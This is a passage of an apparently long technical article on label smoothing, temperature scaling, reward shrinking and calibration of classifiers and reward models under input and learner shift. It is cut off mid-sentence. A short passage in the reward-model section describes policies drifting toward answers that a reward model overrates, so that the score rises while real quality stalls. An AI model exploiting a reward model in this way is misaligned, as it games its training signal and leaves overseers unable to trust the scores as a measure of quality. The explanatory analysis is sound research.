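# Less confident training signals and generalization under distribution shift

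## Guidance signals, confidence and distribution shift

Machine-learning systems learn by adjusting themselves to bring their outputs closer to a target. The target comes from a guidance signal, which can be a label on a photograph, the probabilities from another model, or a numerical reward. The system being trained is called the learner. Guidance signals vary in confidence, which engineers can adjust. Flattening a signal means spreading its probabilities more evenly or shrinking the differences between its rewards. Sharpening does the opposite, pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1 or widening the differences between rewards.

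*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) lists image classifiers, speech recognizers and translation systems trained on flattened labels, and remarks that this common technique was still poorly understood. It is harder to understand under distribution shift, when a signal produced from particular inputs, usually for a particular learner, is used elsewhere, such as on blurrier photographs or to train a newer model. A signal that was confidently right in its original setting may be confidently wrong in the new one. A less confident signal might then do less damage, but it might also just carry less information.

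### Labels, teachers and rewards

The most familiar kind of signal is a label, such as the tag "BMW" that a person gives a photo of a car. Training code usually stores the tag as a hard label, with probability 1 on "BMW" and 0 on every other class. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes.

A teacher distribution is the full set of probabilities that a trained model assigns to the options. Distillation trains a second model, the student, to reproduce these probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* as a way to compress a large model into a small one. In their example, a model that sees a photo of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but "carrot" a far lower one. A hard label omits these relative probabilities. The teacher's confidence in the correct class also varies from photo to photo, so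 the distribution indicates how difficult each example is, as *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (Tang, Shivanna and colleagues, 2020) points out.

A reward is a number that grades something the learner has produced. If a user asks a chatbot to name a color of the rainbow, the answer "green" might earn 0.9 and "brown" 0.1. In reinforcement learning, where rewards are the usual signal, the learner is called the policy. For language models, the rewards often come from a reward model, which has learned from pairs of answers in which a person or an AI marked the better one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the rainbow question to test reward models. The question has seven correct answers, and a good reward model scores them all about equally and above any wrong color. A large gap between the scores for "red" and "green" would show unjustified confidence.

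Reward differences translate into probabilities through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about preferences. In the form that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. A gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance and a gap of 1 to a 73% chance. So a reward model can be overconfident in much the same way as a classifier, even though its output is a score and not a probability.

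### From scores to probabilities

A classifier, or a language model choosing its next word, first computes an unnormalized score for every option. These scores are logits. The softmax function turns K logits into K probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three options and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Training on labels usually means minimizing cross-entropy, which compares a target y with the learner's probabilities p:

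H(y, p) = −Σ_k y_k log p_k

With a hard label as the target, the cross-entropy is −log 0.665, or 0.41 (using natural logarithms), if the first of the three options is correct, and 2.41 if the third is. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

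Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and log K when all K options are equally likely. For three options the maximum is 1.10, and the distribution above has an entropy of 0.83.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k)

It is zero only when the two match. The example distribution is 0.27 from the uniform one, which equals the maximum entropy minus the example's entropy.

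The cross-entropy between a target q and a learner's prediction p equals H(q) + KL(q‖p). Because the target's entropy H(q) is fixed, minimizing cross-entropy also minimizes the KL divergence, which is lowest when the learner reproduces the target distribution, including its spread. Flattening the target therefore tends to flatten the learner's predictions. With a hard label, no finite logits minimize the loss, because widening the gap between the correct logit and the others always lowers it a little further.

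Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8: if the model is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n predictions into bins B_1, ..., B_M by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

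ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9 and gets 80 right, then makes 100 with confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05, or 5%. Real networks can have a much higher ECE. Guo and colleagues measured 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes.

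### Ways of flattening

The simplest method mixes the signal with the uniform distribution. Each target probability y becomes

y(1 − a) + a/K

where a sets the amount of flattening. Applied to hard labels, this is label smoothing. With ten classes and a = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The learner's best logit gap is now finite, at log 91, or about 4.5. Label smoothing keeps the identity of the correct class and adds nothing about which wrong classes are near misses, since all of them get the same share.

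Another method divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

At T = 2 the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02. Very high temperatures bring the distribution close to uniform, and temperatures near zero put nearly all the probability on the top option. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a classifier's prediction on a given input. It also restates an older result that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the one produced by temperature is the closest to the original in KL divergence, provided the original has a single top option.

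The two methods treat small probabilities differently. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which a teacher gives a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. The thousandfold ratio is information about what this 2 looks like, but both probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect the loss. Mixing in a tenth of the uniform distribution over ten digits makes both 0.01 to five decimal places, which practically erases the ratio. Dividing the logits by 5 instead makes the 3 about 1/16 as probable as the 2, and the 7 about 1/63 as probable. This shrinks the ratio from a thousand to four, but a student can now learn from it.

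Raising the temperature makes a single choice more varied, but it doesn't necessarily make a whole text more varied, because language models apply the temperature to one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which the second token is nearly a coin flip after the slightly more likely first token, and nearly certain after the other. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the more likely first token more often, so over some range it raises the entropy of the whole sequence. Whether this matters much in real language models is an open question.

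Rewards have no probabilities to mix, so flattening them means shrinking or capping them. Dividing every reward by 2 does not change which policy earns the most. It matters only relative to another term in the objective, most often a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. With a penalty of strength λ, a reward gap of Δr between two answers multiplies their relative odds under the ideal policy by exp(Δr/λ) (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). For λ = 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4. Halving the rewards lowers this factor to 2.7, as does doubling the penalty. Shrinking preserves the order of the answers and the proportions between the gaps, including gaps that are wrong. If a reward model wrongly prefers "red" to "green", halving all rewards halves both this arbitrary preference and the justified preference for "green" over "brown".

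A cap changes only the rewards above it, setting them all equal to the cap. Losing the order among those rewards hurts if the highest scores mark the best answers, but helps if they mostly mark the reward model's errors.

The last method keeps the signal unchanged and makes the learner's policy less confident by adding an entropy bonus to its objective. The policy then maximizes its average reward plus τ times its entropy H. For a single choice among options with rewards r_k, the solution follows from the same identity that links KL divergence and entropy in Mattei and Loureiro's account. Average reward plus τH(q) equals a constant minus τ times the KL divergence of the policy q from softmax(r/τ), so the best policy is softmax(r/τ), and τ acts as a temperature. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, setting τ to 1 gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while setting it to 2 gives the flatter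 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The reward keeps all its information, but how much of it shows up in the policy's behavior depends on τ.

### What flattening cannot do

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so a trained forecaster that answers with its top option gives the same answers as before. Its accuracy therefore cannot change, on familiar or shifted inputs. (The same is true of mixing with the uniform distribution, for any a below 1.) Guo and colleagues relied on this when they reduced the ECE of their CIFAR-100 network from 16.5% to 1.3% with a single temperature fitted on held-out data.

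Decisions can still change, because many of them depend on more than which option is most likely. Under a rule to act only when confidence exceeds 0.6, a probability of 0.665 leads to action and 0.506 does not. This is one reason overconfidence under shift can do harm even where accuracy cannot be improved.

Flattening can improve accuracy only by changing what a model learns in training. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the large ImageNet collection, keeping the same hard labels throughout. Using a temperature of about 3.3 in the network's own softmax raised accuracy from 76.51% to 77.37%. In their experiments on smaller images, most networks ended training with similar levels of certainty whatever their starting temperature, yet differed in accuracy. Agarwala and colleagues conclude that temperature affects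 accuracy by changing the course of learning, not through final confidence. So a flatter softmax during training is different from a more cautious model afterwards, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

### Calibrated is not the same as unconfident

Low confidence doesn't guarantee that a forecast is informative or well calibrated. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days are more likely to be wet. Simeone (2026) makes the general point in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* that the true conditional probabilities and the base rate are both calibrated, but only the former help anyone decide. A forecaster who gives 60% to calls that turn out right 90% of the time is underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.30.

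Flattening can therefore make calibration worse. If a teacher's top probability of 0.665 was accurate, a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.506, which is about 0.16 too low. Whether flattening improves or worsens calibration depends on how overconfident the signal was originally, which can't be determined from its flatness alone.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor measure of whether flattening a training signal improves it. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives a case in which always predicting 0.5 earns a lower ECE than reporting the true probabilities. The true probabilities are spread over many values, so each value has few outcomes and sampling noise counts as error. A constant prediction pools all the outcomes, which reduces this noise. Cross-entropy avoids the problem because only the true conditional probabilities minimize it in expectation. A drop in ECE after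 flattening is therefore an improvement only if the signal still distinguishes cases as well as it did before.

### Input shift and learner shift

An input shift is a difference in inputs between the data behind a signal and the data it is used on. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) produce such shifts by rotating digits and corrupting photographs, which changes how the images look but keeps the right answer among the known classes. They also test inputs that belong to no known class, where every possible answer is wrong and the best result is low confidence.

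A learner shift is a change in the model that the signal guides, and therefore in the outputs that the signal is used to evaluate. It affects reward models but largely spares ordinary labels, since the tag "BMW" is as correct for a new network as for an old one. Ackermann and colleagues describe how this usually happens. The reward model is trained on answers from an early version of the policy, and as training changes the policy, its answers stop resembling the ones the reward model was trained on. The score keeps rising while quality as people judge it stalls or falls. Even unlimited data from the early policy may not help, because the best fit to the old answers is generally not the best fit to the new ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that this shift can also leave the scores miscalibrated.

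Learner shift can come from swapping models as well as training them. Malik and colleagues found that results could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, even if the reward model scored well on their benchmark.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the two shifts mathematically. They bound the error in the policy's average reward by the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training data, multiplied by an amplification factor C. This factor is at most the product of a part for prompts and a part for the policy:

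C ≤ C_prompt × C_policy

C_prompt and C_policy are each the square root of an average squared ratio between new and old probabilities. Suppose a type of prompt made up 10% of the training data and makes up 50% in use. C_prompt is then 1.7. Suppose also that, for every prompt, a style of answer that the old policy produced 1% of the time now appears 50% of the time. C_policy is then 5.0, and the product is 8.4. A reward model with a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could then be off by as much as 0.42 on average. Actual errors may be far smaller than this worst case. But C_policy is the larger factor because the policy now favours answers that were rare in the data, and training for reward pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, whereas blur in a photograph isn't steered towards a model's errors.

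We can therefore conclude little from a finding that flattening helped or hurt unless we know what was flattened, what information about near misses and rankings survived, and whether the inputs, the learner, or both shifted. We also need to know whether any improvement was in accuracy, in calibration, or only in a score.

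## Classifiers on corrupted images: what caution is worth when accuracy falls

Corrupted photographs are a convenient first case because only the inputs shift, while the labels stay correct. If a classifier's confidence doesn't fall with its accuracy, anyone who relies on its probabilities will trust them too much, and any model trained on them will be overconfident too. How much a less confident forecast helps depends on how far and how often accuracy falls, and on how we score the forecast.

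### The price of caution

Suppose a forecaster picks one of two answers. It is right 99% of the time on familiar inputs ("at home") and 80% of the time on shifted ones, and it can't tell which kind it is facing. It could state a confidence of 0.99, which is accurate at home, or 0.90, which is accurate nowhere. Log loss is the cross-entropy with the right answer as a hard label. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the average losses are:

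- at home, stating 0.99: −0.99 log 0.99 − 0.01 log 0.01 = 0.056
- at home, stating 0.90: −0.99 log 0.90 − 0.01 log 0.10 = 0.127
- under shift, stating 0.99: −0.80 log 0.99 − 0.20 log 0.01 = 0.929
- under shift, stating 0.90: −0.80 log 0.90 − 0.20 log 0.10 = 0.545

Caution costs 0.071 nats at home and saves 0.384 under shift. If s is the chance that an input is shifted, the flatter forecast wins when

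0.384 s > 0.071 (1 − s)

which holds once s exceeds about 16%. Nearly all the saving comes from the mistakes. A wrong answer costs 4.61 nats at a confidence of 0.99 and 2.30 at 0.90, while a right answer costs very little either way.

A milder hedge offers a better tradeoff. Stating 0.95 instead of 0.99 adds only 0.025 nats of loss without shift and removes 0.289 nats under shift, which is three quarters of the stronger hedge's benefit for about a third of its added loss. If the forecaster can state any number, the best one is its overall accuracy, 0.99 − 0.19s, where s is the probability of shift. Any chance of shift therefore justifies lowering the stated confidence, though at s = 5% it only falls from 0.99 to 0.98.

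The 16% threshold applies only to log loss. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so the penalty for a single mistake is at most 1. Other options are expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, and accuracy alone.

| Measure | Cost of stating 0.90 at home | Saving under shift | Chance of shift at which 0.90 wins |
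|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.071 | 0.384 | 16% |
| Brier score | 0.0081 | 0.0261 | 24% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.09 | 0.09 | 50% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | never |

Which row matters depends on how much harm a confident mistake does. Ovadia and colleagues note that log loss can put too much weight on very small probabilities, and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Caution will look better to someone who reports only log loss than to someone who reports only ECE, even if the forecasts are identical.

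### The forecast with the best worst case

The example required a guess about how often shift happens, but a more general argument for flat forecasts does not. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) treats forecasting as a game. The forecaster knows only certain averages, so any distribution with those averages might be the true one. The forecaster states a distribution, and an opponent then picks the true distribution from that set to maximize the expected log loss. The forecast with the smallest worst-case loss is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy.

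The proof is short. Let t(x) stand for the quantities whose averages are known, and τ for the averages. Under mild conditions, the maximum-entropy distribution has the form

p*(x) = exp(α_0 + α·t(x))

for some constants α_0 and α. The log loss of this forecast is −α_0 − α·t(x), so its expected value depends only on the average of t(x). That average is τ for every distribution in the set, which means the opponent gains nothing by switching between them. The expected loss is always H(p*), the entropy of p*. Any other forecast has an expected loss above H(p*) when the outcomes actually follow p*, because cross-entropy is lowest when the forecast matches the truth. Its worst case is therefore worse.

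If we know only that a ten-class classifier's top answer is right 80% of the time, the maximum-entropy forecast gives 0.80 to that answer and 0.022 to each of the other nine, which is the shape of a smoothed label. Its expected log loss is 0.940 nats, whichever classes the errors fall on. A bolder forecast might keep 0.80 on the top answer but put 0.10 on one likely near miss and 0.0125 on each of the remaining eight classes. Its expected loss is 0.639 nats if every error falls on that near miss and 1.055 if none does. The even spread therefore limits the loss from being wrong about the near misses, but its loss is higher than necessary when one has good information about them.

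The theorem has limited use under distribution shift because it requires the known averages to stay the same after the shift, and in the two-answer example accuracy changed. If we know only that accuracy is between 80% and 99%, the forecast that minimizes worst-case loss is 0.80. On unshifted inputs, where accuracy is 99%, this raises expected log loss by 0.181 nats compared with forecasting 0.99. The recommended forecast is still 0.80 whether shift affects half of the inputs or one in a million.

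Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether to maximize entropy. They warn that worst-case methods have their own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. The result for log loss goes back to Flemming Topsøe's work in 1979, and Grünwald and Dawid extend it to other losses. Each loss has its own version of entropy, so maximizing ordinary entropy is right only if log loss is the right way to score predictions.

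### Flattening only where training data were thin

Flattening is expensive at home because the forecaster has to flatten everything. If it could recognize shifted inputs, it would state 0.99 on familiar ones and 0.80 on the others, and caution would cost nothing. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, derive a classifier of this kind from the same game. The opponent now chooses how labels depend on inputs. It may choose anything that agrees with certain averages measured on the training data, and the loss is computed on the test inputs. The solution is

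P(y|x) = exp(r(x) θ·f(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x) θ·f(x, y′))

where r(x) = P_train(x) / P_test(x). Here f(x, y) is a list of features, θ holds their learned weights, and r(x) is the density of training data at x divided by the density of test data there. Without r(x) this would be ordinary logistic regression. With it, every input gets its own temperature, 1/r(x).

Where training data are half as dense as test data, the temperature is 2, and where there are no training data, every option gets the same probability. Where training data are twice as dense as test data, the temperature is 0.5, which makes the forecast more confident. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the top option's probability rises from 0.665 to 0.867.

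Liu and Ziebart also use the ratio during training. They adjust θ until the classifier's predictions on the training inputs, computed with r(x), match the measured averages. Multiplying a finished network's logits by r(x) would be a different method, without the same guarantee.

The derivation assumes that only the mix of inputs changes between training and use, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. It also requires accurate averages from the training data and the densities of both training and test inputs, although unlabelled test inputs are enough to estimate the test density. With too few features, the classifier can satisfy the constraints by making confident predictions only where test inputs are rare, leaving its predictions uncertain where most of them lie.

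The standard alternative, importance weighting, multiplies each training example's loss by P_test(x) / P_train(x), so examples typical of the test data count for more. With limited data, a few examples can get very large weights, and the classifier then becomes confident based on very little evidence. Liu and Ziebart show that importance weighting is a special case of their method that assumes the reweighted averages hold for the test data.

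They compared the robust classifier, importance weighting and plain logistic regression on four public datasets, drawing 50 biased training samples from each. They measured log loss in bits, so a coin flip between two classes scores exactly 1. On three datasets (edible and poisonous mushrooms, car ratings, and tic-tac-toe endgames), logistic regression and importance weighting scored significantly worse than the coin flip, even with heavy regularization, which pulls the weights towards zero. The robust classifier beat the coin flip on all four datasets. On the fourth (nursery school applications), the two bolder methods did better than the robust classifier because the patterns they had learned carried over to the test data.

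These datasets have between 6 and 22 features, and Liu and Ziebart still had to bound the ratio to limit the effect of poor density estimates. They treat estimating the ratio as a separate problem, which is very hard for photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and nobody can estimate a density over so many dimensions directly. Even a perfect estimate might not be useful, because sharp training photos and blurred test photos may hardly overlap in pixel space. r(x) would then be close to zero, and the formula would give a nearly uniform forecast for images that the network still classifies correctly most of the time.

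### One temperature for every image

Engineers mostly use a much simpler method, temperature scaling, which fits one temperature for all inputs, as Guo and colleagues did. A single temperature can't suit both conditions in the two-answer example. If the forecaster's 0.99 is accurate at home, the right temperature there is 1. Lowering its confidence to 0.80 under the other condition takes a temperature of 3.3, which can't be estimated from data collected at home.

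In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues measured the consequences by training networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They fitted temperatures on clean images, then tested the networks on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, at five intensities each. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on ads from the company Criteo, replacing some of its input categories with random ones. For comparison, they included ensembles, which average the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. The table gives ECE over all corrupted versions of each dataset.

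| Dataset | | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| | upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| | upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| | upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

On images, temperature scaling fitted on in-distribution data still improved calibration. But calibration worsened as the corruption grew, and the reduction in calibration error from scaling fell from 61% at the CIFAR-10 median to 38% at the upper quartile. On the advertising data, temperature scaling worsened calibration and raised median log loss from 0.788 to 0.829. The model may have been slightly underconfident on in-distribution data, so that the fitted temperature was below 1 and made the predictions more confident.

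Ensembles did better on images partly because they were more accurate, and probably also because averaging lowers confidence mostly where the ten networks disagree. That disagreement is a rough indicator of where training data were sparse. Ten networks take ten times the computation of one, although Ovadia and colleagues found that five gave most of the benefit.

Their experiment on handwritten digits comes closest to the hedging example. A network trained with stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, was the least accurate method on normal digits. It was also the least confident, and on strongly rotated or displaced digits it had the best Brier score by a wide margin. The method was hard to get working on larger problems, so this result may not apply to modern networks.

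Temperatures fitted on clean images fail in much the same way on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pretrained image encoders, each with a small classifier on top, on images with added synthetic cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under medium cloud (the third of five grades) and 15% under the heaviest. They fitted each temperature on 400 clean images. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, ECE under medium cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Average ECE on clean images was already below 0.04, so the fit had little to correct.

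Replacing the small classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that tracks its uncertainty about the function it is learning, gave a trade-off much like the one between 0.99 and 0.90. It roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy, but tripled ECE on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108. If calibration error under heavy cloud would otherwise be 0.4, halving it reduces the error on those images by 0.2, while the error on clean images rises by 0.072. The average error then falls if more than about a quarter of the images are that cloudy.

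Lehmann and colleagues also tried letting the classifiers abstain. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions raises accuracy on the rest. As the corruption grew, this gain fell to zero, and for a few encoders it turned negative. A higher temperature brings average confidence closer to accuracy but doesn't identify the mistakes. With two classes it leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, and with more classes it can reshuffle the ranking somewhat but adds no information about which images are cloudy.

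### Networks that are underconfident at home

The networks discussed so far were either well calibrated or overconfident on unshifted images, and shift made them more overconfident. Some newer networks are underconfident before any shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the unshifted images correctly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.094 because it was underconfident. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

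The pattern reversed on corrupted images. As the corruption worsened, the older networks became more miscalibrated, whereas ECE fell for the newer ones because their accuracy dropped towards the modest confidence they already had. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by the original procedure, where ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

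Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence that acts as a safety margin when corruption lowers accuracy. Fitted on clean images, it cut ConvNeXt's ECE there from 0.094 to 0.016 by making the underconfident network more confident. It also helped EVA on clean images, but raised its ECE relative to the unscaled network by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth.

Relying on newer networks to be underconfident in this way would be unwise. Hekler and colleagues did not establish what causes the underconfidence, though they list architecture, pretraining and regularization as possible causes. When they retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin lesion images and then corrupted the images, ECE rose along with the error rate, as it does for older networks.

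### Comparing the remedies on real shifts

Artificial blur and noise are easy to produce, but they may not resemble the shifts that matter in practice. The broadest comparison on natural shifts is by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks. In one, the training mammograms came from one scanner and the test mammograms from others. Another used tissue slides from hospitals with different staining protocols, and a third used images from wildlife cameras in new places.

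They crossed five training losses with ten ways of adjusting the probabilities afterwards. The baseline loss was ordinary cross-entropy. The other four all discourage confidence:

- Label smoothing, with 5% of the label spread over all classes.
- Entropy regularization, which subtracts 0.1 times the entropy of the prediction from the loss, so that spread-out predictions earn a small bonus.
- Focal loss, which multiplies an example's log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 3 and p = 0.9 the factor is 0.001, so training almost stops pushing once the network is fairly sure.
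- Label smoothing and entropy regularization together.

Roschewitz and colleagues used these same strengths for all tasks and chose them by calibration on in-distribution data, because data from a future shift is not available for tuning.

Without adjusting the probabilities after training, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization worked best under shift. For networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On two of the tasks, its ECE was half that of plain cross-entropy. Neither method was as consistent on its own, perhaps only because each was too weak at the chosen strength. Accuracy hardly differed between the losses, so training for less confident predictions improved the networks' probabilities but not their ability to recognize shifted images. Once the researchers adjusted the probabilities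 after training, no loss consistently beat plain cross-entropy.

The most reliable adjustment was to fit the temperature on the usual held-out images plus about 10% as many photographs of textures, which were unrelated to the task and labelled with the uniform distribution. Any confidence on a texture photo counts as an error, so the fitted temperature goes up. In the two-answer example, if the forecaster were as confident about textures as about everything else, adding 10% as many examples with 50/50 labels would raise the best temperature from 1 to 1.6 and lower the forecaster's stated confidence from 0.99 to about 0.945. This is close to the mild hedge that captured most of the benefit.

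This helped under shift even for medical scans, which look nothing like textures. Energy-based calibration, a more elaborate method that had previously set records on corrupted images, computes a separate temperature for each image and also uses unrelated photographs. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same photographs to the simpler methods, the differences between the methods were no longer significant. Making classifiers more cautious overall seems to have mattered more than adjusting the caution for each image.

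They also tested density-aware calibration, a practical method related to Liu and Ziebart's idea. It measures how far an image lies from its nearest training examples in the network's internal representations, which avoids estimating a density over pixels, and adjusts the temperature accordingly. Calibration improved substantially on the mammograms, got worse for some combinations on the tissue slides, and barely changed on several other tasks.

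The usual tradeoff appeared on five of the eight tasks, where better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on unshifted images, most clearly for the methods that used texture photos. Flattening the predictions further didn't always improve calibration under shift, either. For ensembles of three networks, adding texture photos often worsened calibration on the shifted images too, presumably because averaging had already made the predictions cautious enough. The best results came from ensembles of networks that had started from large pretrained models, with an ordinary temperature fitted to each network before averaging.

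### When the labels themselves are uncertain

Temperature scaling has another weakness, which appears even when the inputs don't change. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the common methods for adjusting probabilities after training all assume hard labels in the calibration data. If people disagree about an image and the dataset records only the majority answer, the fitted temperature reflects how often the network matches the majority.

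Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures fitted to hard labels with temperatures fitted to the full distribution of human answers. The data were CIFAR-10 images with about 51 human labels each, and sentence pairs for which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the temperature fitted to hard labels was too low. The temperature fitted to human answers was about 1.3 times as high for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for sentence pairs.

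These ratios may be somewhat off, because Dogah fitted the first temperature by log loss and the second by Brier score, but the direction was the same in every case. The choice of target can also determine whether a temperature looks better or worse. For one small language model, the higher temperature improved the Brier score against the human answers from 0.184 to 0.140 but worsened the ECE against the majority label from 0.091 to 0.130.

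## Label smoothing in image classifiers and language models

Label smoothing mixes each hard label with the uniform distribution. Unlike temperature scaling, which adjusts the probabilities of a trained network, it changes the training targets, so it can change what the network learns, including its accuracy and which answers it is most confident about.

Label smoothing comes from *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which used a smoothing strength of a = 0.1 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It improved accuracy slightly, lowering the network's error rate from 23.1% to 22.8% in the survey by Müller and colleagues.

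### A limit on the logit gap

With smoothing, the correct class has a target probability of 1 − a + a/K and each wrong class has a/K. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these targets. Under the softmax, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the best gap between the correct logit and each of the others is

log[(1 − a + a/K) / (a/K)] = log(1 + K(1 − a)/a)

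At a = 0.1 this is about 4.5 for 10 classes and 9.1 for 1,000.

The smoothed loss rises when a network exceeds the best gap. With ten classes and a = 0.1, the loss is 0.50 at a gap of 4.5 and 0.90 at a gap of 10. With hard labels, the same change would lower the loss from 0.09 to almost zero. The smoothed loss combines the ordinary cross-entropy with a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution. The penalty's weight relative to the cross-entropy is a/(1 − a), or one ninth at a = 0.1.

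The best gap is the same for every training image, no matter how ambiguous, and for every wrong class, no matter how similar it is to the right one.

### Tight clusters and better calibration

Müller and colleagues looked at how this affects the network's internal representations. The last layer of a classifier compares a vector x, which represents the image, with a template vector w_k for each class. The logit is the product x·w_k, and the squared distance between the two vectors is

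‖x − w_k‖² = x·x − 2x·w_k + w_k·w_k

The first term is the same for all classes, and the last is usually about the same, so a higher logit means a shorter distance. Smoothing therefore pulls each image close to the template of its own class and pushes it equally far from all the others.

To check this, they picked three classes at a time and projected the image vectors onto the plane through the three templates. With hard labels, the images formed broad clusters. With smoothing, the clusters were tight and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. One example used two similar classes, toy poodles and miniature poodles, and one very different class, tench, a fish. With hard labels, the poodle images varied in how much they resembled a tench, but smoothing practically erased this variation. Losing this information makes smoothed networks worse teachers in distillation, but it hardly affected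 their own accuracy. With smoothing, accuracy went from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet.

Calibration improved much more. The table compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of networks trained on hard labels, the same networks after temperature scaling, and networks trained with smoothing.

| Task | Hard labels | Hard labels, temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
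|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 (a = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 (a = 0.1) |
| English-German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 (a = 0.1) |

Temperature scaling did slightly better than label smoothing on all three tasks, and it doesn't require retraining. If calibration on familiar inputs is the only goal, there is little reason to smooth the labels.

Smoothing improved the translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, although its log loss got worse. Müller and colleagues also tried a range of temperatures on the model trained with hard labels, and none raised its BLEU score as much. Better calibration therefore explains only part of the improvement.

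### Wrong labels and the best amount of smoothing

One possible reason for smoothing to help is that some training labels are wrong. Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, turned this idea into a prediction of how much smoothing is best. Suppose a share c of the labels is correct and the network memorizes all of them, giving each recorded label its target probability p. If we then score the network against the true labels, its average log loss with two classes is

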